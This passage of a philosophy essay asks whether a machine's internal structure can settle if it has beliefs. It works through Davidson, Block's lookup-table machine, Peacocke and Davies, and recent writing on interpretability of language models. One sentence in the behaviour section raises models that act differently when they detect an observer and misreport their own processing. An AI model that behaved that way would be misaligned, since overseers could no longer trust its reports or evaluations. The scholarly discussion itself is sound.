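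Davidson allows that the makers could take Art apart and calculate how he would react to an unusual situation, whereas finding out how a person would react requires an experiment. Davidson considers this advantage unimportant, because the makers would still have to interpret the behaviour they had calculated, using the same standards of consistency and good sense that they would use for a human being.

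### From a known program to an unknown thought

Art's makers know his physics. In *Representation and Interpretation*, Davidson considers a designer who knows a machine's program, and who has included elements in it that are supposed to represent objects and facts. Why wouldn't the designer know what the machine is thinking? Davidson's answer goes roughly as follows:

1. A program is a matter of syntax. It settles which marks the machine accepts, what it does with them and which marks it produces, and it describes all of these by their form alone.
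2. The content of a thought depends on relations between the thinker and the world. Columbus could have been wrong in believing that the world was round, but he could not have believed it if there had been no world.
3. So the program by itself does not settle what the machine's states are about, or whether they are about anything. An element that represents London for the designer may not represent London for the machine.
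4. To decide which of the machine's states are beliefs, and what their contents are, someone has to judge how they fit together with one another and with the world. That requires norms such as consistency and reasonableness.
5. These norms have no role in understanding a program.
6. So knowing the program need not reveal what the machine thinks, or even whether it thinks.

A simple program illustrates the third step. Suppose it reads a number every minute and prints a warning when the number goes above 70. One copy runs in a greenhouse, where the number comes from a thermometer. Another runs in a museum, where it comes from a counter at the door. The two copies have identical code, but one's warnings are about heat and the other's are about crowding. If a third copy received random numbers, its warnings would not be about anything. Someone who had only the program could not tell which copy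 it was.

The fourth step applies even when the connections with the world are known. Suppose a household robot enters a certain state whenever it rains. The state might be a belief that it is raining, a desire to stay in, or merely a physical effect of the rain, like rust. We would have reason to call it a belief if the robot brought in the washing when it wanted the washing dry, stopped watering the garden, and expected the path to be slippery. It would be reasonable to do and expect these things if it were raining, and we judge that by our own standards, as Davidson says we must.

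For Davidson, then, the program settles neither what a machine believes nor whether it has any beliefs. It leaves out the machine's relations to the world and the rational pattern that gives a belief its identity, and a machine with no such relations or pattern would have no beliefs.

One could respond that psychologists should stop describing inner states by their contents, as scientists who want the precision of molecular biology probably would. Davidson agrees that such a science would avoid descriptions like "believes that the world is round", but he denies that it would be able to explain thought and action by describing the same states another way.

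Davidson compares beliefs with solubility. People once could say only that salt dissolves because it is soluble, which means little more than that something about salt makes it dissolve. Chemists can now describe the structure responsible, so they no longer need the word "soluble" to explain what happens. Davidson thinks that beliefs are also dispositions to cause things, but that neuroscientists, or engineers who know the program, could not replace them in the same way. "Soluble" just stood in for a structure that nobody had described yet, whereas we specify a belief by its rational relations to other attitudes and to the world, which a description of the mechanism would leave out. He concludes that the looseness between mental and physical descriptions does not come from ignorance, so learning more will not remove it.

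The third step is hard to dispute, but it concerns a program considered on its own. Researchers who train a truth probe also know which sentences they gave the network and which of those are true, so they are relating its internal states to something outside it. Davidson needs the steps about rational norms to answer these researchers, and even those steps show only that facts about the mechanism are not enough to attribute a belief. He ends the essay with a stronger claim, that the only way to tell whether a device has beliefs is to interpret its behaviour as we would a person's. Someone could accept all six steps and still think internal findings count as evidence alongside behaviour.

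### What typed conversation leaves out

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test that seems to fit Davidson's view very well. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a woman and a computer, without seeing either, and tries to work out which is which. The computer does well if it often fools the interrogator, and nobody examines its insides or asks about its program.

In *Turing's Test* (1990), Davidson agrees with Turing that the test should hide some things from the interrogator. If he discovered that his best friend had hatched from an egg or was made of silicon, he would change his mind about what people can be made of, but not about whether his friend was a person. In *Representation and Interpretation*, he says that even reconstituted orange juice would do if it could perform the same way as the materials in our heads. These examples are probably the most persuasive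 part of his case, because most of us have never seen inside our friends' heads, and it is hard to imagine a report of what was inside that would convince us they had never believed anything.

Davidson simplifies the test so that the interrogator talks to one object and has to decide whether it is thinking. He drops the human competitor because an object might think and still be easy to tell from a person. If the object gives fluent and sensible answers in English, this cannot be an accident, and the interrogator can conclude that knowledge of English and of the world is somehow responsible. But that knowledge might belong to someone secretly typing the answers, or to a programmer who understood English and gave the object only formal connections between words. The interrogator would then be right to find the answers meaningful, although the object meant nothing by them.

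Davidson thinks the test is inadequate because it "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed", not because it keeps the interrogator from looking inside the object. The interrogator needs to see how the object's words depend on things they can both perceive, such as whether it says "dog" when a dog comes in.

Davidson argues that meaning depends on history as well as on present dispositions, so a machine's present behaviour may not be enough to show that it thinks. A programmer could give a computer a camera and make it produce "That's a dog" in front of dogs, although dogs had played no part in its past. Davidson compares this with a man who has never met a dog but learned the word "dog" from "cogs", a different kind of creature that looks exactly the same. The man means cogs by "dog", so when he sees his first dog and says "That's a dog", he is mistaken, although he says just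 what we would say. We can usually guess a person's history in outline as soon as we see them, but Davidson thinks we may have to watch a computer for long enough to see it acquire a history.

### The physical facts that Davidson lets in

In his essays on machines, Davidson accepts several kinds of physical fact as evidence, a broader range than the word "behaviour" suggests. Chalmers says that Davidson's interpreter can use only behaviour, whereas the interpreter described by the philosopher David Lewis starts from all the physical facts about a person and can therefore consider internal mechanisms. Chalmers's description of Davidson fits the method that Davidson proposed in 1973 for interpreting speakers, but not the essays on machines.

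One internal fact that could matter is whether the object itself is responsible for its output. Davidson says that if we found a radio receiver inside Art, and learned that someone was sending signals to make him move, we would no longer be tempted to credit him with a mind. This internal finding therefore bears on whether Art has a mind. Davidson could say that it matters only because it shows that the behaviour is someone else's. But he also says that it is important to our decision that Art is made like a man, and that any important difference under the skin might make us hesitate. He does not say which differences are important. These remarks are hard to reconcile with his later confidence about the silicon friend, unless he meant differences in organization rather than in material. Other philosophers have since argued that internal differences matter, using imaginary machines that find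 every reply in an enormous lookup table.

Davidson thinks the object's body matters too, because the object must be able to respond to many of the things we respond to, and we must be able to see it doing so. He calls this a three-way interaction between the object, the interpreter and the world they share. Its sense organs need not be like ours, since blind people perceive many of the same things as sighted people. But if it differed too much from us in what it could perceive, how it moved or how it showed its feelings, that would limit how far we could communicate with it and, in his view, how far it could think.

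The object must also have learned from the world. A thought about squid has to trace back somehow to squid. Davidson says that even an exact duplicate of himself, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp, would have no thoughts, because it would lack this history.

Finally, the object needs a great many beliefs and desires. Davidson describes a computer that tells travellers that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30. He says the computer does not know this, because it does not know what a flight is, where Turin is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. A chess computer does not literally want to win either. To want that, it would need to understand what winning is in general, and have other desires that could compete with this one or fade after many defeats.

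Suppes had already objected in 1985 that Davidson's standards are too high for animals and small children. *Thought and Talk* had argued that a creature cannot have beliefs unless it understands language and has the concept of belief. Suppes replies that a monkey that picks up a stick to get a banana from outside its cage surely expects to reach it. A child learning to crawl soon has views about what is possible, long before saying a word. At 22 months, children speak one word at a time, and it is hard to credit them with a general concept of belief or truth. If nobody can have one belief without a whole system of them, it is also unclear how anyone acquires the first few. Davidson's later remark in *Turing's Test* that thinking is a matter of degree, as it is in a developing child, partly answers this. It also suggests that a machine might partially meet his conditions, in which case there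 would be no simple yes or no answer to whether it has beliefs.

A language model meets some of Davidson's conditions much better than the computers he knew did. No hidden person types its answers, and a model that can explain what a flight is, find Turin on a map and say what day follows Tuesday is quite unlike his timetable computer. But a model that only exchanges text does not perceive the dogs and rainstorms that the people it talks to perceive, and it is unclear whether its training counts as the right kind of history.

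### Telling that something thinks without knowing what it thinks

In Turing's test, the interrogator can discover that an object thinks only by discovering some of its thoughts. Davidson remarks that everyday life is usually different. We can often tell that something thinks just by looking at it, or from being told that it is a man or a woman, without knowing any of its particular thoughts. So there can be good evidence that something thinks when there is no evidence of what it thinks.

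Whether something thinks and what it thinks are separate questions when we are looking for evidence, but the facts that answer them are closely connected. Davidson's holism rules out a thinker with no particular thoughts.

The evidence in these everyday cases is physical. We see a human body and infer that its owner thinks, because we have successfully interpreted many other people. Davidson does not discuss whether we could do the same with machines, but his view seems to allow it. Suppose engineers had built hundreds of machines to the same design and trained them in similar ways, and people had found them all easy to interpret. An engineer who opened a new machine and recognized the design could then reasonably expect it to think, before it had said anything. This internal finding would be evidence that the machine has beliefs, but would provide almost no evidence about what it believes.

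The engineer's inference would rest on a generalization that allows exceptions, a kind Davidson accepts, and that is drawn from earlier interpretations of behaviour. Relying on those interpretations limits the inference's use for language models. People disagree about whether any of these models think, so there is no agreed set of cases to generalize from.

### Belief and acceptance

Some recent writers also want to put behaviour first, but for reasons that have little to do with Davidson's. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, criticize a common way of looking for beliefs in language models. Researchers list the features a belief should have, then look for an internal state with those features, often using a probe. Herrmann and Levinstein's list, for example, requires that a system's beliefs are mostly true, fit together, occur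 across many subjects and guide what the system does.

Friedman and Duede's main objection is that a state could have all these features without being a belief. It might instead be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which is treating something as true for a practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. For example, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence. She reasons from his innocence, keeps the rest of her case consistent with it and lets it guide what she says in court. But she may not believe it, and she might not rely on it in decisions outside the case, such as whether to lend him her car.

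Philosophers distinguish belief, which responds to evidence and otherwise stays much the same across contexts, from acceptance, which varies with what is at stake. Suppose a model describes a bridge as safe. Researchers could raise the stakes without changing the evidence by asking the model first to caption a photograph of the bridge and then to plan a route over it for a heavy lorry. They could also keep the task fixed and add an inspector's report about cracks. If the model believes the bridge is safe, the report should change its assessment, but the higher stakes alone should not.

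A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones does not test for any of this. It would presumably give the same reading whether the model believed that the bridge was safe or merely accepted it. Some philosophers also think beliefs are fragmented, so that a person may act on different ones in different contexts. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe could detect this either.

This is a good objection to relying on current probes, but it does not rule out a probe that could make the distinction. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable training data would be a research task in itself. Researchers might do it by varying the stakes and the evidence separately while recording a model's activations. They would need to understand the model's behaviour to set this up, but the result would still be a finding about the model's internals.

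Friedman and Duede also warn that researchers may find only the concepts they were looking for. In studies of networks trained on the board game Othello, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the squares by colour or from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. A probe for truth might likewise be detecting whether experts widely believe a sentence, since the two labels would agree on most of the training sentences. Davidson similarly warns that something may be information for Art's makers without being information for Art.

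The same finding inside a model can support opposite conclusions about whether it has intentions. While a model is writing a couplet that will end with one rhyme, a second possible rhyme can remain active and affect the words before the ending. The philosopher Williams takes this to suggest that the model is not committed to its choice as someone with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that sensible people often keep a second plan available and let it influence how they carry out the first. They think researchers would need to know how the model manages its aims in a wider range of situations before deciding between these readings.

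Their general argument comes from neuroscience. In 2017 Krakauer and colleagues argued that neuroscientists had become too interested in circuits and should begin by studying behaviour carefully. They suggested that nobody would discover flight by examining an ostrich feather on its own. They also discuss weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. Researchers had studied the fish's responses by applying signals to the whole body. When they observed the fish hunting, they realized that whole-body signals were mostly communication, whereas prey produced much more localized signals. They then tried localized signals and discovered a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

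The example supports studying behaviour first, but not ignoring the mechanism, since watching the fish hunt led to a discovery about the brain. Friedman and Duede accept this, and think that internal methods may produce important results, though not the largest part of the explanation. They share Davidson's conviction that an attitude shows itself only in a wide pattern of behaviour, but they do not appeal to his claims about rationality or strict laws.

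Some proponents of this view propose observing models across many kinds of conversation instead of searching for internal states. Researchers would vary the instructions, the wording of requests, the tools available and how much of the earlier conversation the model can use. They would also look for severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability in question.

One of Friedman and Duede's examples is an experiment by Geng and colleagues (2025). The experimenters asked models for their views on moral and political questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and observed related choices, such as whether the model picked disposable or reusable cutlery. The models then debated the question, faced attempts to persuade them, or read about it. When the experimenters tested them again, both the stated views and the choices had shifted. Friedman and Duede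 leave aside whether models have beliefs, and point out that one can report this result without claiming that they do. The result also doesn't show whether the models had changed their beliefs or only what they accepted. A debate gives a model new reasons, but it also changes the situation in which the model answers, and the bridge example suggests that researchers would have to vary these separately.

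Behaviour can also mislead researchers. Friedman and Duede note that models' reports about their own processing are often inaccurate, and that behavioural tests have to allow for systems that act differently when they detect an observer. If a model did this consistently, more conversation might not expose it, and a finding inside the network could be better evidence.

### Does ChatGPT need internal representations?

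In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) make the much bolder claim that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from the observation that when someone asks it for the capital of France, it understands the question and gives the right answer. They then use inferences that we take for granted with people. Anything that reliably answers questions on a subject knows something about it, and anything that knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, and anything that acts has intentions and goals.

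These steps resemble Davidson's view that attitudes come in connected groups. Cappelen and Dever mention his claim that beliefs are by nature mostly true, but they do not commit to any view of what beliefs are. They treat an answer as evidence of knowledge, just as finding Jones, knife in hand, beside a corpse is evidence that he is the murderer. Jones could be innocent, but that bare possibility does not weaken the evidence.

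Cappelen and Dever trust the starting observation because they think people are extremely good at telling what has a mind. We hardly ever think that a pavement has beliefs or that a friend has none. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, may have briefly fooled people, but they soon noticed that something was wrong. Cappelen and Dever also discuss the worry that our skill may really be in recognizing people, who happen to have minds. In that case, our record would be little evidence of how well we judge machines. Davidson would have reason to share this worry, since he thinks we can take a person's words at face value only because we can assume a normal human history.

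A critic might say that ChatGPT cannot be reasoning because it has no internal representations to reason with. Suppose we ask a chatbot how many results are possible when four people run a race and exactly two of them tie. There are six ways to choose the pair who tie, and six ways to order the pair and the other two runners, which makes 36. If the chatbot answers "36" without showing its working, the critic says, we have no reason to think it went through these steps. When we look inside, we see only a huge amount of arithmetic on activations.

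Cappelen and Dever argue that finding a representation inside a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mental state, rather than replying that researchers will find the missing steps. To show that it is not necessary, they imagine a speaker whose brain contains a "Chomsky module", named after the linguist Noam Chomsky, that encodes the rules of grammar. She rarely uses it when talking and instead produces sentences by shortcuts, such as remembering an old sentence and swapping a few words. In idle moments the module checks the shortcuts and corrects any that break the rules. Cappelen and Dever think that she is following the rules of grammar, although a recording of her brain while she talked would show only the shortcuts.

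They then move the module's job outside her head, to a linguist who corrects her mistakes or a community whose members correct one another's speech. If following a rule can depend on things outside the speaker, researchers may fail to find a step of reasoning inside a model even though the model is reasoning. This argument owes more to Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following, and to Saul Kripke's interpretation of it, than to Davidson. It works best against the view that a failed search proves there is no reasoning. It does not show that the search is pointless, since a researcher who studied how the speaker acquired her shortcuts would discover the module's role.

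To show that finding something inside is not sufficient, Cappelen and Dever consider a network that identifies animals in pictures. Researchers pick a unit and calculate which image would activate it most strongly. The result looks like a dog's snout, so they conclude that the network recognizes dogs partly by detecting snouts. But the image is only a pattern of pixels that the researchers called a snout. If a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, that would not mean you were thinking about Argentina.

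Cappelen and Dever's reasons come close to Davidson's distinction between syntax and semantics, because both hold that a pattern inside a system has no meaning on its own. They disagree with Davidson about how much outside evidence is needed. He thinks the interpreter must watch the machine respond to a shared world, whereas they think typed conversation is enough. They argue that a model's training text already connects it with the world, since people wrote the text about real things. Similarly, we can talk about Plato, or about mountains we have never visited, because other people's words connect ours to them.

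Davidson's wording partly allows this reply. He requires only that a thought about squid trace back "somehow" to squid, and a model's use of the word does so through people who saw squid and wrote about them. But he also says a programmer's knowledge of dogs need not give a computer any knowledge of dogs, and he might say the same about the knowledge of millions of writers. A person who learns about Plato from books already has thoughts about people, books and conversations that come from direct experience of them. A model trained only on text has no such experience to build on, so the comparison with Plato does not settle whether text alone would satisfy Davidson.

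Cappelen and Dever's argument about the snout also gives internal findings a larger role than the phrase "neither necessary nor sufficient" suggests. They allow that a pattern could come to represent snouts because, for instance, snouts reliably cause it. They also allow that results from inside a network, together with further philosophical argument, might support conclusions about its thoughts. Researchers can test whether snouts reliably activate the unit by recording its activity while they show the network many pictures with and without snouts.

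## The view that internal structure settles whether a system has beliefs, but not which

Davidson admitted that finding a radio receiver inside Art would stop us crediting him with a mind. Some philosophers think such discoveries matter much more than Davidson allowed. On their view, a system cannot believe anything unless its insides work in a suitable way, however sensibly it talks. They can still agree with Davidson that, once a system passes this internal test, we find out what it believes by interpreting it. We could then learn from a fluent machine's internals that it believes nothing, but if it does have beliefs, we could not learn from its internals what they are.

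### A machine that looks up every reply

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the best-known argument for an internal test. Block argues against the idea that a system thinks if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. He chose the word "capacity" to make this idea as strong as possible. Paralysed people cannot reply, and clever people sometimes pretend to be stupid, but both still have the capacity. It is also hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

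Block asks us to consider every conversation that people could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because English has finitely many words and people type at a limited speed. A large team of programmers, with a very large grant, picks out all the conversations in which one party's remarks are sensible. To keep the personality consistent, they might use the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. They record these conversations on tape, and a simple machine uses the tape as follows:

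1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

In Block's example, everything the machine says is sensible, and would have been if the interrogator had asked something else. The machine contains only a tape and a search procedure. If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun before the conversation began. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

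Block argues that we don't change the meaning of "intelligent" when we treat a system's hidden machinery as relevant to whether it is intelligent. He imagines a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant against both, but is only copying each grandmaster's moves against the other, a trick he read about in a comic book. When we find this out, we stop treating his games as evidence of intelligence, and nobody thinks we have changed what the word means.

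Davidson would say that typed conversation leaves out too much, because the interrogator cannot see whether the machine says "dog" when a dog comes in. Block extends the example to meet this objection. A creature could have eyes that send its brain pictures made of black and white dots, and only finitely many sequences of such pictures are possible in a given time. So programmers could in principle list a suitable movement for every sequence of sights and sounds and give the list to a robot.

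Davidson could still deny that the robot thinks, on the grounds that it never learned anything from dogs. Its tape would then matter only as evidence of its history. It is hard to invent a case that separates these two explanations, because a robot that compiled its own list from experience would have to do much more than look things up. Ben-Yami rejects Block's explanation for a different reason, arguing in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

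### Martians who think differently

Block argues that psychologism allows for thinking creatures whose insides differ from ours. Suppose we meet Martians who behave just like us. We trade with them, watch their films and write for their journals, and then psychologists discover that their minds work very differently from ours. One species might draw inferences directly from sentences of its everyday language, while the other first translates them into an artificial language that makes their logic explicit. It would be absurd to conclude that the Martians had never had a thought. Psychologism requires only that at least one kind of processing cannot produce intelligent behaviour.

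The Martians also help explain why someone might accept an internal test for whether a system has beliefs but leave the content of those beliefs to interpretation. If a Martian and a human both say that the shops close at six, and both hurry to arrive by half past five, the difference in their inferences gives us no reason to assign them different beliefs.

Block does not say what kind of processing is good enough. He thinks the machine lacks a certain "richness", which may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving. He wishes he could be more specific but says he does not need to be, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied that paper clips were alive, even if we did not know how to define life. This is a fair defence of his argument. An inspector could use the argument to rule out a machine that uses a lookup table, but would have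 no list of features that qualify a machine as a believer.

### The body controlled from Mars

Christopher Peacocke described a similar case in *Sense and Content* (1983), which Byrne's *Interpretivism* quotes and discusses. A computer on Mars uses radio to control a human body whose brain has been removed. The computer holds a vast but finite list of statements about what a typical human would do, given a certain history and stimulation, so it can make the body act exactly as a human would in any circumstances. Peacocke judges that the body has no propositional attitudes and is "just a Martian marionette".

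Peacocke's example matches the whole range of human behaviour, whereas Block's original machine matches only conversation. The body in Peacocke's example has no brain and is controlled by signals from Mars, which are selected from a list of responses.

Peacocke's case probably depends on the list, as Block's does, rather than on the remote control. Byrne points out that we could shrink the computer to the size of a brain and put it in the skull, which he thinks should make no difference to our opinion of the body's mental life. Conversely, suppose surgeons moved a woman's living brain to a laboratory and connected it to her body by radio. She would presumably still believe that it was raining when rain fell on her body, so the long-distance connection would not rule out beliefs. Byrne himself considers Peacocke's verdict debatable.

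Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, draws a different lesson by imagining a variant of the story in which Martian scientists move a robot's limbs and speech organs themselves. The beliefs behind the robot's behaviour belong to the scientists. Egan compares the robot to someone who kills under a hypnotist's control. She thinks a court that knew about the hypnotist would not convict that person of murder, because the killing did not result from the person's own beliefs and desires. She concludes that our everyday notion of a believer includes an "autonomy condition", which requires that no outside agent controls the subject's body. The condition would exclude her robot, but not a machine that carried its own lookup table.

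### One cause behind several inferences

The cases from Block and Peacocke each rule out an extreme design. Martin Davies (1991), in *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, gives an argument that could rule out far more. It concerns what someone needs in order to have a concept. Consider three inferences:

- Oscar is a bachelor, so Oscar is unmarried.
- Elmer is a bachelor, so Elmer is unmarried.
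- Hugo is a bachelor, so Hugo is unmarried.

According to Davies, our ordinary conception of a thinker includes the idea that someone who understands these inferences accepts them all because of a single capacity, her mastery of the concept of a bachelor. Davies then argues that a single capacity requires a single inner state that explains all three inferences. He calls this causal systematicity.

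Suppose two programs are told that Oscar, Elmer and Hugo are bachelors, and both conclude that all three are unmarried. One has a separate entry for each man, while the other has a rule that attaches "unmarried" to any name attached to "bachelor". Deleting the first program's entry for Oscar would leave its conclusions about Elmer and Hugo intact, but deleting the second program's rule would remove all three conclusions. Only the second program is causally systematic, although both gave the same answers before the deletions. If the first program had an entry for every man anyone could ask about, no question about bachelors would reveal the difference.

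A shared part is not enough. Both programs might send their answers to the same printer, and unplugging it would stop all three answers, but the printer plays no part in how either program gets from "bachelor" to "unmarried". In a passage Egan quotes, Davies requires that the common mechanism "actually mediate between inputs and outputs" in accordance with the pattern.

Many neural networks of the time seemed unlikely to meet this requirement, because they spread each piece of information over many units. The researcher Paul Smolensky had acknowledged that such a network's activations for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar resemble one another without containing an identical part. No single state would then contribute to every inference about coffee. Davies thought that if our brains turned out to be like this, we would have to consider whether we are thinkers at all.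 The only way to rule out in advance the possibility that we are not would be to say that being a thinker is entirely a matter of behaviour, and he found that even less attractive.

Egan thinks this is a false choice. Children can attribute beliefs competently by about age six, and there is no evidence that they have any opinion about how brains store concepts. We can agree that the three inferences come from one capacity and let psychologists discover what it consists of. This seems right. Riding a bicycle is one ability, but nobody infers that a single state of the rider must be involved in every turn and stop.

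Davies's argument is also a problem for the view that structure bears only on whether a system has beliefs. His requirement applies to each concept separately. Suppose an engineer looks inside a program and finds a general rule about bachelors but only a list of separate entries about uncles. By Davies's standard, the program could believe that Oscar is a bachelor but not that he is an uncle, so the engineer would have learned something about what it believes. Someone who wants to leave content entirely to interpretation would have to weaken the requirement, perhaps by asking only that enough of a system's inferences have common causes.

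### Pure and supplemented interpretationism

An interpretationist does not have to credit the Aunt Bertha machine with beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) draws on William Child's (1994) distinction between pure and supplemented interpretationism. On the pure view, being suitably interpretable as having certain beliefs is enough for something to have them. On the supplemented view, it is enough only if certain background conditions also hold.

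Interpretationists have reason to add a condition for having beliefs, because we could interpret even a thermometer as believing that the room is at 20 degrees and wanting to tell us so. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that Daniel Dennett and others avoid this result by requiring that talk of beliefs explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermometer doesn't meet this condition, because we can explain it well by saying that liquid expands as it warms.

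It is less clear what Dennett's condition implies about Block's machine. The best explanation of why it made a particular pun is that a programmer put the pun on the tape. But if we cannot search the tape, we will predict its next remark much better by asking what Aunt Bertha thinks and wants. An interpretationist who wants to be sure of excluding the machine needs a condition about its insides, for example that it does not simply copy its replies from a stored list. Other conditions could be that no outside agent controls the system, as Egan suggests, or that the system has learned from the world, as Davidson requires.

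Byrne shows how such conditions could fit into an interpretationist theory. His version relies on an Ideal Interpreter, a human being idealized so that she never misapplies our ordinary methods of interpretation. Someone believes that it is raining if and only if this interpreter, when suitably informed, would be disposed to say that they believe it. Her initial information cannot include the person's beliefs, because that would make the theory trivial. But it can include the fact that the subject is a hollow shell controlled from Mars, if that would count against its having beliefs. Byrne adds that neither Davidson nor Dennett thinks the interpreter needs to look inside the head, so this would change their view.

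The theory limits how we can state the background conditions. Suppose one of them is that no thinking being controls the subject. To apply it to Peacocke's body, the interpreter would have to know whether the Martians think. Byrne points out that the Martians might themselves be puppets of Venusians, who might be puppets of Plutonians, and the interpreter might never reach an answer. It would be better to give her facts she can check without first deciding what thinks, such as that signals from elsewhere move the limbs, or that the system copies each reply from a list.

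An interpretationist should also be able to explain why the background conditions matter. One reason might be that we should interpret only what a system does itself, and the punning machine repeats what its programmers wrote. However, Block notes that it is logically possible for the recorded conversations to come into existence without programmers. A machine using a tape that formed by chance would not be repeating anyone's words. If it would still lack beliefs, the reason must have more to do with the lookup process than with who wrote the words.

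A condition against copying stored replies would exclude fewer systems than it might seem to. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss characters that Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. A program records each character's observations as English sentences and gives the important ones to a language model, which uses them to plan the character's day. One character whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party invited everyone in town and used their suggestions to plan it. These characters depend heavily on stored sentences, but they use them to make new plans rather than repeating them as replies. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that every viable interpretationist theory implies that such characters have beliefs and desires. A condition against copying stored replies would not change this conclusion, though someone who added Davidson's requirement that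 a thinker must have learned from the world might disagree with it.

### Whether a structural bar is a psychophysical law

The principle that emerges from Block's example is:

(T) Nothing that works purely by looking up stored replies has beliefs.

If (T) has no exceptions, it looks like the kind of law that Davidson said could not exist, because it connects a description of machinery with a description that uses the word "beliefs". It also resembles the supposed law about brain state B, which required us to assign a woman a belief about Tahiti that contradicted everything she said and did. Under (T), we could not interpret the Aunt Bertha machine's conversation as expressing beliefs, however coherent it was. By contrast, Davidson could easily accept that no stone has beliefs, because stones do nothing that we could interpret as rational.

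A defender of (T) could reply that it is a conceptual truth, like "no bachelor is married", and so not a law of nature. Block treats the question as one about our concept of intelligence, and says his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. Davies described his own argument, in *Aunty's Argument and Armchair Knowledge* (2004), as "relatively non-empirical". Davidson himself accepts that some principles help to define what we are talking about, such as the principle that "longer than" is transitive.

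This reply is weaker than it looks. Block considers what he would say if human beings turned out to work like his machine. He is unsure, but he would admit that the machine was intelligent if, as one theory has it, the word "intelligence" refers to whatever kind of processing people have. But then (T) would depend partly on the discovery that human beings don't work by looking things up. Block thinks we obviously don't, and he is surely right, but we don't establish this by analysing a concept. The reply also concedes that (T), a principle about machinery, is constitutive of belief. Davidson would resist this, because he held that the constitutive principles of belief are norms of rationality.

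Another option is to treat (T) as a hedged law. This would remove the conflict, since Davidson accepts hedged laws connecting the mental and the physical. Rough versions of (T) also have apparent exceptions, such as Block's example of someone who understands only English but has memorized replies in Chinese. She looks up everything she says in a Chinese conversation in memory, but she has plenty of beliefs. The word "purely" excludes her case, but it would also exclude any machine that combined a large table with a few other methods. The main drawback of hedging (T) is that an internal finding would then be evidence about whether something has beliefs but would no longer settle the question.

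The remaining reply is that (T) concerns abstract organization, not physical kinds. A lookup table could be stored on magnetic tape, in silicon, on cards in a drawer or in the memory of someone who can recite thousands of pages. Physics has no term for what these have in common. (T) therefore does not connect beliefs with anything in the vocabulary of physics, so it is not a psychophysical law in Davidson's sense.

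But Davidson's reasons go further than his definition. He argued that a program does not settle whether a machine thinks, and a program is also an abstract form of organization. Another of Block's examples shows that it may be unclear which organization matters. Block imagines a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in your body and uses the results to make a robot behave exactly as you would. He thinks, though he is not certain, that this computer is not intelligent, because it is only working out the paths of particles. Someone else could describe the same machine, just as correctly, as reproducing the full organization of your brain, and conclude that it thinks.

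None of the three replies is completely satisfactory, but (T) may not need much protection. It does not predict any mental events and, unlike the law about brain state B, does not assign anyone a particular belief. A supplemented interpretationist who wants a positive rule can say that a system has beliefs if we can interpret it as rational and it does not merely look up its replies. Applying this rule requires interpreting the system, so the rule does not replace rational standards with physical ones.

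So Davidson could accept (T) and keep his anomalism, but he would have to give up his claim that interpreting a device's behaviour is the only way to tell whether it has beliefs.

### Lookup and general computation in language models

No real language model could be a complete table of the kind Block describes, because the table would be too large. Block's rough calculation starts from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and colleagues that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of these make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. This does not weaken Block's argument, which needs only a logically possible machine. But a system of realistic size that handles new conversations well must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations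 in storage.

Many kinds of system fall between a lookup table and a thinker. Block suggests that a limited number of stored conversations, combined with tricks like those of the early chatbot ELIZA, might converse as well as most people, because people get bored and stop listening. Researchers therefore have to look at what a network has learned.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss two relevant experiments. In one, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a network to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock: five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. At first the network got every training example right but did badly on sums it had not seen, apparently because it had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it also did well on new sums. The researchers found that the network had learned a general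 method, and that further training had then removed the parts that stored memorized answers.

This experiment shows why looking inside can help. The network answered the training sums correctly both before and after the change, but in different ways. Its behaviour on new sums also revealed the difference, whereas no new question would expose Block's machine.

The other experiment used the board game Othello, which can begin with any of four moves. Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from games that began with three of them, then tested it on games that began with the fourth. Goldstein and Levinstein report that it played equally well in the new games, although a table of the training games would have contained none of them. Both experiments used a network trained for a single task, so they show that networks can learn general methods, but they don't show how much a large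 chatbot relies on such methods.

According to Goldstein and Levinstein, later work by Lin and colleagues in 2024 suggested that the Othello network gets from board positions to moves using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few simple principles. Goldstein and Levinstein say this may make the network's behaviour look less psychological.

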